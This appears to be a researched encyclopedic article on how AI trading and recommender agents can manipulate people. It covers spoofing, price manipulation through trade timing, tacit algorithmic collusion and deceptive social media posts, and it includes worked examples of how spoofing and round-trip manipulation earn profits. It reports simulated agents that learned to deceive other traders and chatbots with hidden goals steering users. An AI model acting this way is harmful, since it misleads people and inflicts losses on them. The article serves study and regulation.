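# AI agents and the manipulation of people through markets and online platforms

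## What does it mean for an AI agent to manipulate people through a market or platform?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as placing orders or publishing posts, without a person approving each one. Such agents trade assets and post on social networks under rules written for people. The people there draw conclusions from what they see, such as a price, a queue of buyers or a post with many likes. An agent manipulates them when it influences them by misleading them or bypassing their judgment. It may do so because its operator wants it to, or because its training has led it to behavior that happens to serve its goal. Economists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers who have worked on the problem disagree about where manipulation begins.

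### How agents learn

AI agents vary in how autonomous they are. In *SoK*, a survey of security problems in commerce between AI agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "autonomous financial agent" only for software that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions on its own without approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This excludes chatbots that give investment advice but cannot trade, assistants that wait for a person to confirm, and older trading bots that follow fixed rules. The definition also covers only language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions. Much of the research on markets concerns simpler agents that start with no knowledge of language or finance and learn by reinforcement learning.

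Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, so that it repeats whatever earned it more reward. According to the economist Itay Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, algorithms trained this way differ from earlier trading software because they find their own strategies instead of carrying out ones their owners chose. These may be strategies the owners would never have thought of.

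The method that economists mostly use to study this is Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every action. Each entry is a running estimate of the payoff of that action in that state, counting both the immediate profit and whatever follows. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, give the rule, which in slightly simpler notation is:

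Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q_old(s, a) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the action, π the payoff just received and s′ the next state. The "max" term is the highest estimate in the table for any action a′ in s′. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets relative to the old estimate, and ρ sets how much a future payoff counts now.

Suppose the table assigns a value of 10 to buying when the price is steady. The agent buys, makes a profit of 4, and enters a rising market, where its best action has an estimated value of 20. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the new experience is worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, and the entry rises from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 22 = 11.2. If the purchase had lost 4 instead, the new experience would be worth −4 + 18 = 14, and the entry would still rise, to 10.4. An action that loses money can therefore gain value in the table if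 it leads to a state where the agent can make money. One way to reach such a state is to change what other traders do next, and the update rule has no term for how the profit arose.

The agent also has to try different actions. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's version, it picks a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. That probability shrinks towards zero during training. The agent can therefore discover a profitable trick that nobody programmed into it and keep using it.

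### What people read in an order book and a feed

Most modern exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, the public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at each price. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015) describes an order as a commitment to buy or sell up to some quantity at a stated price or better. An order trades at once if it matches one on the other side. Otherwise, it joins the queue at its price until it is matched or its owner cancels it. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest any seller will accept is the ask, and traders usually take the midpoint as the current price.

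Traders study the queues because they help predict the next price move. With 900 shares waiting at the bid and 300 at the ask, the "queue imbalance" is (900 − 300) / (900 + 300) = 0.5, on a scale from −1 for heavy selling pressure to 1 for heavy buying pressure. Gould and Bonart tested this measure on ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks throughout 2014. Compared with a model that assumes imbalance carries no information, it improved forecasts of the direction of the next price move by about 50 to 60% for stocks under $50, and by 10 to 30% for stocks over $100. *Understanding the worst-kept secret of high-frequency trading* (2023) takes its title from how familiar professionals are with this effect. The available profit is modest, however, because the price change that an imbalance predicts is typically smaller than the gap between bid and ask. *Trade arrival dynamics and quote imbalance in a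 limit order book* (2013) points out this limit, which means a trader cannot simply buy whenever the bid queue is long.

Part of the explanation is mechanical, since the bid falls when its queue runs out and a short queue tends to run out sooner. The rest comes from what people infer from each other's trades. Someone who knows that an asset is worth more than its price will buy it, and others can see the buying. In the market that Dou, Goldstein and Ji model, everyone sees the total of all orders, but nobody can tell informed orders from those placed for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. So the dealer who sets the price treats all buying as some evidence of good news and raises the price. This is one source of price impact, the change in price that a trade itself causes. An agent with no information can therefore produce the same evidence as an informed one.

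On a social platform, the corresponding machinery is the recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. X, formerly Twitter, released code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *X's algorithm source code drops*. As X describes it, the system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, and a model derived from the Grok-1 language model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each. Engagement means clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, which platforms use to measure success. Each post's score is a weighted combination of these predictions. For example, if a like had an invented weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of each would score 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 and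 rank higher, though fewer people would like it. A post's truth affects its score only to the extent that it affects what users do.

Twitter's earlier formula also multiplied probabilities by weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called the formula's release the first by any major social platform. Outsiders may now learn less from the code than they did then. Gregor Wiedemann notes in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now selects the posts.

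### Where manipulation begins

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or chooses through messages, whether honest or dishonest. It overlaps with manipulation, but each can occur without the other. A lying advertisement is both, a well-argued leaflet is only persuasion, and a fake buy order manipulates without saying anything to anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines the terms slightly differently. It counts every attempt to change belief or behaviour as persuasion, and treats manipulation as the kind that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion works only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. Manipulation can also use true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of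 someone who tells you about real recent crashes to keep you off a plane.

That paper supplies the vocabulary that much later work on AI uses. It sorts definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each can be illustrated with the same hypothetical trading program, which places a large buy order, waits for the price to rise, sells what it already owns, and cancels the order.

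A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. One can check for this by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through somebody's beliefs or behaviour. The trading program has such a path because it earns more when others believe the demand is real. But a system may never discover the behaviour that would increase its reward, so an incentive is only a reason to suspect manipulation.

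Intent concerns whether the system acts on the incentive reliably. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this does not imply that the system has a mind, and does not excuse its designers. One test is to change the consequences and see whether the behaviour changes, for example whether the program would stop placing the orders if other traders stopped looking at the order book. A program that placed such an order once, during random exploration, would not have intended anything in this sense, although the people it misled would have lost just as much. Several proposed tests are hard to apply because they require access to how the system represents the world, which is not easy to read from a Q-learning table or a language model.

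Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, someone who knows about the influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. The trading program is covert because its order looks like any other. A feed is harder to judge because hardly any user understands how a recommender works, so a loose reading of the definition would make every feed covert.

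The harm criterion depends on whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. Researchers can estimate the loss to a trader who bought at an inflated price, but to assess harm to a user whose tastes have shifted over a year of recommendations, they need to know how those tastes would have shifted anyway. Every possible comparison (a chronological feed, a rival's feed, no platform at all) also involves a judgment about which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues use the four criteria to lay out possible definitions of manipulation, but find problems with including any of the criteria.

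Philosophers doubt in particular that manipulation must be covert or harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups theories of manipulation by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery, or pressure. Nagging and guilt trips are standard examples of manipulation, but they aren't hidden. Manipulation doesn't always hurt its target either, since someone can manipulate a friend into staying away from an abusive partner. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will cover every case. One proposal the entry reports, from Michael Klenk, fits software rather well: a manipulator influences people without regard to whether the method gives them any reason for what it gets them to do. A profit-maximising algorithm meets that description even if it isn't designed to deceive.

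Lawyers need a test that courts can apply, and they tend to base it on intent or harm. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, whereas Akbulut and colleagues count even a failed attempt as a harm. The Act also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) interpret that word in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, but warn that covertness is a good but imperfect proxy. Where the system has no purpose of its own to examine, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing one to it based on the designer, the product, the user or the foreseeable effect.

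The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers still disagree on how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. On the plain definition, manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgment. This definition doesn't require intent or a proven loss, so one can ask what an algorithm did to people before asking who is to blame.

### Three routes to the people affected

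An agent can plant false signals that people rely on. In spoofing, the clearest example, a trader places orders that it intends to cancel, so that others see demand or supply that is not there. If 600 of the 900 shares in the bid queue above belonged to a spoofer, the true imbalance was zero. Prices can also be false signals, since momentum traders buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. On a feed, likes from accounts that an agent controls make a post look popular.

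Messages are the more familiar route. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. In finance, false claims are often part of a pump and dump, in which someone pushes up a price through trades or talk and then sells to the buyers this attracts.

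The slowest way to manipulate people is to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender cannot make anyone addicted in a single step, but that a capable system optimising over many steps could shift a user's preferences gradually. For example, it might lead someone into a long video series that they keep watching because of the hours they have already spent on it. This kind of influence is the hardest to establish, because no single recommendation has to be false or even unwelcome, and the user's tastes would have changed somewhat anyway.

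### Orders, discoveries and disobedience

The same misleading post or trade order can come about in different ways. In the simplest case, a person tells the agent to produce it, and the agent is a tool. An agent may also discover manipulation while pursuing a lawful goal. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, David Byrd (2025) built a simulated trader whose only reward was the change in its portfolio's value, and let it set the tone of social media posts that another trader read. It learned to slant the posts to increase its profit, although Byrd had not asked it to deceive.

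Disobedience is different because the agent breaks a rule it was told to keep. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, prompted a model in one condition to use specific manipulative cues in pursuit of a covert goal. In another, they gave it a covert goal without directing it to use such cues, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A deceptive message might follow the instructions in the first condition but would violate them in the second. Experiments of the first kind measure what a model can do, not what it does unprompted, and neither kind measures how often manipulation happens on real markets and platforms.

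An agent can harm people without breaking any rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in the United States, but tacit collusion, in which rivals earn more than competition allows, involves no agreement or message between them. Regulators have looked for evidence of communication or intent because they believed people could hardly sustain such an arrangement otherwise. Goldstein reports that in simulations, learning algorithms sustain it with neither, making the market less liquid and its prices less informative. These agents exploit a rule that permits the harm, so obeying the rules more strictly would not prevent it.

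Whether an agent's conduct counts as market manipulation can depend on the country. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation must be intentional in the United States but need not be in the United Kingdom, so an algorithm that misleads other traders without provable intent might break the rules in London but not in New York.

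## Can a trading algorithm learn to manipulate prices by itself?

Learning algorithms have found ways to manipulate simulated markets by themselves. They started from ordinary orders to buy, sell and cancel, and nobody rewarded them for deceiving anyone. It is less clear whether they would do the same on a real exchange, because every simulation has to assume how prices or other traders respond to an order, and manipulation is profitable only if they respond in certain ways.

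Earlier experiments built more of the manipulation into the program. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo describe a 2016 experiment in which the program chose from a list of actions that already included spoofing, and only had to learn when spoofing was profitable. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta came closer to having a program discover manipulation by itself. He used a genetic algorithm, which varies its strategies at random and keeps the better ones, and in an artificial market with trend-following traders it arrived at a pump and dump. The same year, Wang and Wellman pitted a program designed to spoof against a detector, and the program learned to disguise its orders as legitimate ones, according to Byrd's summary in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). Byrd asked whether an honest developer could create a spoofing program by accident.

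### An agent that learned to spoof

Byrd's simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Five hundred placed bids and offers at random around a private estimate of what the stock was worth. Another 500 compared the market price with their own estimates and traded on the difference. The last ten predicted short-term price moves from the order book, as high-frequency traders do, so an order that never traded could fool only them.

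The agent learned by Q-learning and had six actions, all of which honest traders also use. It could buy a fixed quantity at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell everything it held, cancel its open orders, replace them with new ones, or do nothing. Its only input was the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it held stock, whether it had open orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. Its reward was the gain or loss in dollars whenever it sold, less a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange.

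These actions are enough for spoofing. The agent can buy stock, bid for more that it does not want, then sell its stock and cancel the bids once traders who read the order book have pushed up the price. The unwanted bids earn nothing themselves, but Q-learning can still assign them value because they lead to a profitable sale.

Byrd first tested an agent that could only buy, sell or wait. It earned an average of $405 per simulated day. When the agent could use all six actions and place bids of 1,500 shares, it averaged $120,997. Byrd had also trained a detector on the orders of a hand-written spoofing program, to discourage spoofing in later experiments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector gave the restricted agent practically 0 and the unrestricted one an average of 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a fixed spoofing rule built from the same six actions. These scores show only that the agent's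 orders came to resemble those of a known spoofer, but given the jump in profit, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

The traders who read the order book bore the losses. When the agent's bids were for 1,500 shares, the fastest of these traders lost $101,012 a day and the others lost an average of $546,697 each, while the average random trader gained $7,732 and the average value trader gained $2,068. The fastest order-book reader made money when the agent's bids were for only 750 or 1,000 shares.

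Byrd presumes that the bystanders gained because the order-book readers could no longer exploit them. This doesn't fit the figures well, since all but the fastest reader were already losing slightly when the agent was unable to spoof. Multiplying each group's average by its number of traders shows that the ten readers together lost about $5.0 million a day. Of this, the random traders gained about $3.9 million, the value traders $1.0 million and the agent $0.12 million. The readers were mostly trading at bad prices with traders who had nothing to do with the scheme. The agent gained only about 2% of what the readers lost, so measuring the harm by its profit would miss nearly all of it.

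The agent's average profit fell to $61,764 when its bids grew to 2,500 shares, although the readers lost even more. At that size it also had occasional catastrophic days, and Byrd suspects that somebody had then accepted the bids it meant to cancel.

The simulation also favoured the agent. The agent's messages took 33 nanoseconds to reach the exchange, while those of the fastest order-book reader took 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long. The readers followed a fixed rule, so they kept relying on the order book however much money they lost.

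### When spoofing pays a market maker

Byrd's result comes from a single simulation, so it doesn't show how unusual the circumstances must be to produce it. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a November 2023 working paper by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, uses mathematics to work out when the most profitable strategy includes spoofing, rather than training one particular algorithm. Under those conditions, any algorithm good enough to find the most profitable strategy will spoof.

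Their trader is a market maker, who offers both to buy and to sell and earns money from the spread, the gap between the bid and the ask. Market makers dislike holding much stock, because its price may fall, and dislike owing stock for the opposite reason. In the model, the payoff at each step is:

payoff = change in wealth − α × q²

Here q is the number of units the market maker holds (negative if it owes them) and α is its aversion to inventory. Suppose the spread is one cent, so that each completed offer earns half a cent, and α is 0.001 dollars. The penalty per step is then 0.4 cents for holding two units and 0.9 cents for holding three. The third unit therefore adds 0.5 cents to the penalty each step, which cancels the gain from buying it after one step. If α were a tenth as large, this would take ten steps.

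At each step, the algorithm can offer to buy or sell one unit, place a large offer that expires before the next step, trade immediately at the going price, or do nothing. The order book is buy-heavy if the queue of buyers is more than twice as long as the queue of sellers, sell-heavy if the reverse is true, and otherwise neutral. A large offer shifts the book towards its own side, and the effect lasts into the next step because other traders take time to react.

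A market maker that wants to sell stock it holds can offer a unit for sale immediately. Or it can first place a large offer to buy, which makes the book buy-heavy, and offer the unit for sale one step later, when more buyers are arriving. Cartea and colleagues prove that the second approach is the best strategy for some range of α if two conditions hold. In a buy-heavy book, an offer to sell must be more likely to find a taker than an offer to buy, and in a sell-heavy book the reverse must be true. They also assume that each offer's chance of finding a taker rises or falls steadily as the book becomes more buy-heavy. The spoofing comes from the order in which the algorithm uses the actions on its list, since no single action is spoofing by itself.

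The market maker's tolerance for inventory matters because someone may accept the large offer, leaving it with more stock when it wanted less. Above a certain α, the risk is never worth taking and the algorithm won't learn to spoof. As α falls, spoofing becomes more frequent. A firm that reduces its algorithm's aversion to inventory may therefore make it more manipulative without meaning to. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) also point out in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a set of slides on the same model, that a trader with no spread to pay would gain nothing from spoofing, because it could sell at once for the same price.

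A less expected result is that the market maker sometimes wants somebody to accept the large offer, because it can then resell quickly to the buyers whom the offer attracted. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a later version of the model, no longer calls this spoofing and reserves the word for offers the trader hopes nobody will accept. The distinction matters in law because the Dodd-Frank Act defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. García Arenas argues that a market maker who is glad to buy and resell in this way is still doing more than making a market. In the model, at most one unit of a large offer can trade, so a large offer earns no more in itself than a small one, and the only reason to choose it is its effect on other people.

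Cartea and colleagues checked the two conditions against data for six Nasdaq stocks in April 2023: Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla. They added imaginary one-unit offers to the back of the real queues and counted how many would have traded. For Cisco, an offer to sell had a 6.7% chance of trading within five seconds in a sell-heavy book and a 17.7% chance in a buy-heavy one. For Microsoft, the chances were 55.8% and 62.9%. Both conditions held for all six stocks, whether the algorithm acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second.

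This is good evidence that the incentive exists on a real exchange, but it does not show that any algorithm has acted on it, because none traded in the study. The data record how people responded to that month's imbalances, most of which were presumably genuine, but a spoofer needs people to respond the same way to a false one.

The spoofer must also be able to create the imbalance. The 2023 model assumes that a large offer always tips the book. When Cartea and colleagues let the offer sometimes fail to do so, the result held for most stocks up to a failure rate somewhere between 20% and 50%. For Cisco and Intel, which had the longest queues of the six stocks, the limit was between 4% and 20%. With about 2,000 Cisco shares waiting on each side, a spoofer would have to bid for more than 2,000 shares to make the book buy-heavy, and might end up buying far more than one of them. García Arenas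 reports that manipulation still arises in a version of the model where several units can trade.

### Buying slowly and selling fast

Spoofing depends on people who read the order book. A trader can also manipulate a price through completed trades alone, provided that several small trades move the price further than one large trade of the same total size. Tsaknaki and colleagues study this case. Their market consists of two equations, given here for a purchase of v units:

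new price = old price + θ × v^δ + random noise

price paid per unit = old price + κ × v

The first equation describes the trade's lasting impact on the price. The impact scales with θ, and δ determines how fast it grows with the size of the trade. If δ is 1, doubling the trade doubles the impact, but if δ is 0.5, the impact grows with the square root of the trade's size, so the trade has to be four times as large to double it. Many studies of real markets have found that the immediate impact of single trades grows less than proportionally with their size. The second equation adds a temporary cost, because a large order has to accept worse prices. This cost per unit rises by κ for each unit traded. For a sale, both effects push the price down.

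The trader must make a round trip, starting and finishing with no holdings. This rules out profits from owning something while its price happens to rise. If a round trip makes money on average, economists call it dynamic arbitrage or price manipulation, following a 2004 definition by Huberman and Stanzl.

Ignoring noise for now, suppose the price starts at 100, a trade of v units moves it by the square root of v, and execution costs 0.5v per unit. A trader buys one unit in each of four steps, then sells two units in each of two steps.

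| Step | Trade | Price before | Price per unit | Cash | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 1 | 100.00 | 100.50 | −100.50 | 101.00 |
| 2 | Buy 1 | 101.00 | 101.50 | −101.50 | 102.00 |
| 3 | Buy 1 | 102.00 | 102.50 | −102.50 | 103.00 |
| 4 | Buy 1 | 103.00 | 103.50 | −103.50 | 104.00 |
| 5 | Sell 2 | 104.00 | 103.00 | +206.00 | 102.59 |
| 6 | Sell 2 | 102.59 | 101.59 | +203.17 | 101.17 |

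The trader pays 408 and receives 409.17, a profit of 1.17. If the impact is proportional to v instead, the four purchases still cost 408 and the first sale still brings in 206. But this sale now lowers the price by 2, from 104 to 102, so the last two units sell for 101 each. The trader receives 206 + 202 = 408 and makes no profit.

The difference comes entirely from the first sale's effect on the price. Under the square-root rule, selling two units together lowers the price by only 1.41, though buying two units separately raised it by 2. The last two units therefore sell for 0.59 more each, which accounts for the full 1.17. Under the proportional rule, splitting an order doesn't change its total effect on the price, so buying slowly and selling fast has no advantage. No other schedule would work either. With proportional impact, the average profit from any round trip is (θ/2 − κ) times the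 sum of the squared trade sizes, which is zero in this example because θ/2 and κ are both 0.5.

The trick also works in reverse, by selling borrowed units slowly and buying them back quickly. Either way, the profit comes from other people in the market, in this example whoever bought the last four units at prices that the trader's own purchases had raised. Tsaknaki and colleagues' model uses two equations to represent everyone else in the market, so these people do not appear in it.

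### Learning it from noisy data

Someone who knew these equations could calculate a profitable round trip. Real traders don't know them and have to work from past trades, in which each order's impact is mixed with random price moves. Tsaknaki and colleagues asked whether a learning algorithm would do better in this position than a trader who relies on a model.

The learner used deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method with two neural networks. One network chooses how much to trade and the other estimates how well that will turn out, so the agent can trade any amount up to a limit. Its only inputs were the time, its holdings and the price, and it trained on 500 round trips of 21 steps each. The model-based trader was given the correct form of the equations but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. An optimiser then calculated the best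 schedule. The true value of δ was 0.1, an extreme case in which a trade of ten units moves the price only about 1.26 times as far as a trade of one.

Each learned strategy then made 1,000 test round trips. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of a unit of money. The model-based trader's figures are averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

| Volatility per step | Learner (500 round trips) | Model-based (500 orders) | Model-based (5,000 orders) | Optimiser given the true values |
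|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |
| Intermediate (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |

At low volatility, the model-based trader beat the learner when it had ten times as much data, but lost heavily when it had the same amount. Its estimates were then poor, and the optimiser treated them as exact. In one low-volatility sample of 500 orders, for example, the estimated execution cost was about a third of the true cost, and underestimating that cost leads to too much trading.

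Compared with the other traders, the learner did best at intermediate volatility. Its profit was small but clearly distinguishable from zero. The model-based trader with 5,000 orders earned 1 on average, and its result differed significantly from zero in only 5% of the repetitions, about as often as expected by chance. Even the optimiser with the true values, which earned five times as much as the learner, had such variable results that its profit over 1,000 round trips could have been luck. The learner's results varied much less, which suggests that it took smaller positions.

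At high volatility, no strategy made a profit distinguishable from chance, and the model-based trader lost money with either amount of data. The worked example shows why. Adding random price moves with a standard deviation of 1 at every step leaves the average profit at 1.17, but the profit's standard deviation is then about 5.8. A trader would need roughly a hundred round trips to be reasonably confident that the strategy worked at all, which makes a profitable schedule much harder to find.

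The study doesn't settle which row is closest to a real market. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the high volatility value from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, which would make failure the realistic case. However, that figure is the volatility over a whole order lasting 0.39 of a trading day, and the model applies it at each of 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it would be about 0.0037, much closer to the intermediate level, where the learner succeeded.

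The agent also discovered less by itself than the word "discovered" suggests. It bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last, but the round-trip rule forced that final sale. The reward at each step, price × v − κ × v², also credited the agent immediately for buying. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first instead. It mainly had to learn how much to buy at each step, and it learned this well. For a trader who buys at a steady pace for 20 steps and then sells everything at once, their formula gives a maximum average profit of about 5, which is what the agent earned at low and intermediate volatility. It did not find the more complex schedules that earned the optimiser between four and five times as much.

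Byrd's agent was less constrained, since its reward did not favour placing bids that it would later cancel. His experiment is therefore better evidence that manipulation can emerge from a plain profit motive. The experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues better shows how little data an algorithm needs to exploit a weakness in the way prices respond.

### From simulations to exchanges

Small changes to the worked example would wipe out the agent's profit. A fee of 0.15 per unit on the eight units traded would cost 1.20, more than the whole profit. If the price rose by 4 during the purchases but slipped by 0.30 before the first sale, that would cost the agent the same amount. On real markets, part of a trade's impact on the price may fade, and Tsaknaki and colleagues list fading impact and competing traders among the things that future work should add. Competing traders could cost the agent even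 more. A rival who noticed the pattern and sold a single unit just before the agent started selling would lower the price by 1 and cost the agent 4.

Some simplifications make manipulation look harder than it is. If somebody bought one unit at that moment because the price was rising, the agent would gain 4 instead of losing 4. The trend followers in Mizuta's market bought for this reason, and real markets have momentum traders. García Arenas makes a similar point about the market-making model, which leaves out any effect of a large offer on later prices. If such offers did move prices for a while, manipulation would be profitable more often.

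The most doubtful assumption is that the victims never learn. In Byrd's model, traders who read the order book could lose half a million dollars a day without changing how they trade. In Cartea and colleagues' model, an offer's chances of trading depend on the state of the book, not on how often the book has misled people. García Arenas concedes that these chances may change as others adapt to the algorithm, and may or may not stabilize.

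Still, a trader who ignores the order book to avoid being fooled gives up useful information, because real imbalances do predict prices. García Arenas cites a theoretical model by Williams and Skrzypacz in which spoofing persists in equilibrium, when every trader is already responding as well as possible to the others. Cartea and colleagues cite a study of the Korea Exchange that could identify individual traders and found that human spoofers made substantial extra profits from spoofing. Some real traders evidently do respond to false orders, and an algorithm could exploit them as people have.

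A trading algorithm would first have to find out that prices respond to its orders, and whether it can depends on how its developers train it. Learning on a live market is expensive because the algorithm has to make many bad trades, so Cartea and colleagues expect market makers to do most or all of the training offline. An algorithm that practises on recorded prices can't learn to manipulate anyone, because the recording stays the same whatever it does. It can learn to manipulate in a simulator whose traders react to its orders, or if its developers let it go on learning after they release it. Developers have good reasons to want such a simulator, since without one they can't see how their algorithm would affect a market. But the more realistic the simulated traders are, the more the algorithm can learn from them about how to mislead real ones.

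## Can trading algorithms act together against other investors without communicating?

An algorithm that can move prices by itself could earn more if other algorithms pushed prices in the same direction. In simulations, learning algorithms have acted together without exchanging messages. Some held back their orders so that each kept more of the profit from its information. Others, which could plan ahead, inflated a price together and then sold to momentum traders. It is much less certain that algorithms owned by rival firms would do this on a real exchange.

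The debate started with research on product prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had Q-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices for competing firms. The algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. When the economists forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The algorithms were sustaining tacit collusion by punishing price cuts. Unlike a shop, which can see exactly what its competitor charges, a trader mostly sees a market price that combines everyone's orders.

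### Two informed traders and one price

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the experiment to a financial market. In each period, simulated traders deal in a new asset that expires when the period ends, much like an option on its last day. Two speculators, each run by its own Q-learning algorithm, know exactly what the current asset will pay, but otherwise know only the previous period's value and price. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. "Information-insensitive" investors, who could be pension funds hedging a risk or private investors who follow charts, buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price from the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, balancing the cost of holding inventory against the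 gap between the price and the asset's value.

The more the speculators buy on good news, the more they raise the price against each other. Let d be the gap between the asset's value and its long-run average, λ the price rise per unit bought, and I the number of speculators. Each speculator's order is then:

under competition: d / ((I + 1) × λ)

in a cartel: d / (2 × I × λ)

Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth 12 more than average, and each unit bought raises the price by 1. Leaving out noise, the possible outcomes include these:

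| Behaviour | Units each buys | Price rise | Profit each | Remaining gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Cartel | 3 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| One speculator cheats on the cartel | 4 and 3 | 7 | 20 and 15 | 5 |

Both algorithms earn more in a cartel than under competition, but each could earn even more for one period by cheating. Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the cartel profit.

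### Punishment when prices are clear

With very little noise trading, the algorithms scored about 0.75 on average over 1,000 runs. Each earned about 54 per period, roughly 10% more than under competition. A perfect cartel of two earns 12.5% more (18 instead of 16 in the example), so the algorithms captured most of the possible gain from collusion. The information-insensitive investors lost about 108 per period. By the paper's formulas, they would have lost about 98 to two speculators who competed, so collusion accounted for only about 10 of the loss.

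To find out what kept the algorithms from cheating, Dou and colleagues waited until training had finished, then added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the speculators. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual one had no effect. At 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both speculators traded aggressively in the next period, to a similar degree in each case, and slightly more than usual in the period after that. Forcing one speculator to overtrade set off the same response. It gained at its rival's expense for one period, and then both traded aggressively and both lost. Because the algorithms respond to the price, a noise trader's order can set off the same punishment as a speculator's overtrading. When the economists hid the previous price from the algorithms, the collusion score dropped to zero.

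The algorithms learn this rule in training, without anyone programming it and without reasoning about each other. Early on they act mostly at random, and aggressive orders earn the most against a random opponent. As random moves become rarer, both algorithms trade aggressively all the time, their profits shrink, and the estimated value of aggressive orders falls. Eventually cautious orders have the higher estimated value whenever the last price moved only moderately with the asset's value. Both algorithms then trade cautiously, which produces another moderate price move, so the pattern continues. After a sharp price move, aggressive orders still have the higher estimated value, so both algorithms trade aggressively, which serves as the punishment.

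### Caution when prices are noisy

With heavy noise trading, speculators can learn little from the last price about what a rival did, and the punishment disappears. When one speculator overtraded, the other did not react. Each still earned about 54 per period. Dou and colleagues attribute this to "over-pruning", in which an algorithm stops placing aggressive orders after a few bad results.

The bias arises because Q-learning updates its estimate of an order's profit only when it places that order. Suppose an aggressive order earns 10 on average and a cautious one 9, the algorithm's estimates start out correct, and luck raises or lowers an aggressive order's profit by 60. Ignoring future payoffs and taking α = 0.1, one unlucky trade cuts the estimate for the aggressive order from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The algorithm then chooses the cautious order and tries the aggressive one again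 only in a random experiment. A lucky trade raises the estimate to 16, but the algorithm then keeps placing aggressive orders, and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, so both speculators become too cautious, and each benefits from the other's caution.

The effect of weighting future profits more heavily is consistent with this explanation. When noise was low, algorithms that gave these profits more weight colluded more, as one would expect if later punishment could reduce them. When noise was high, the weight made almost no difference.

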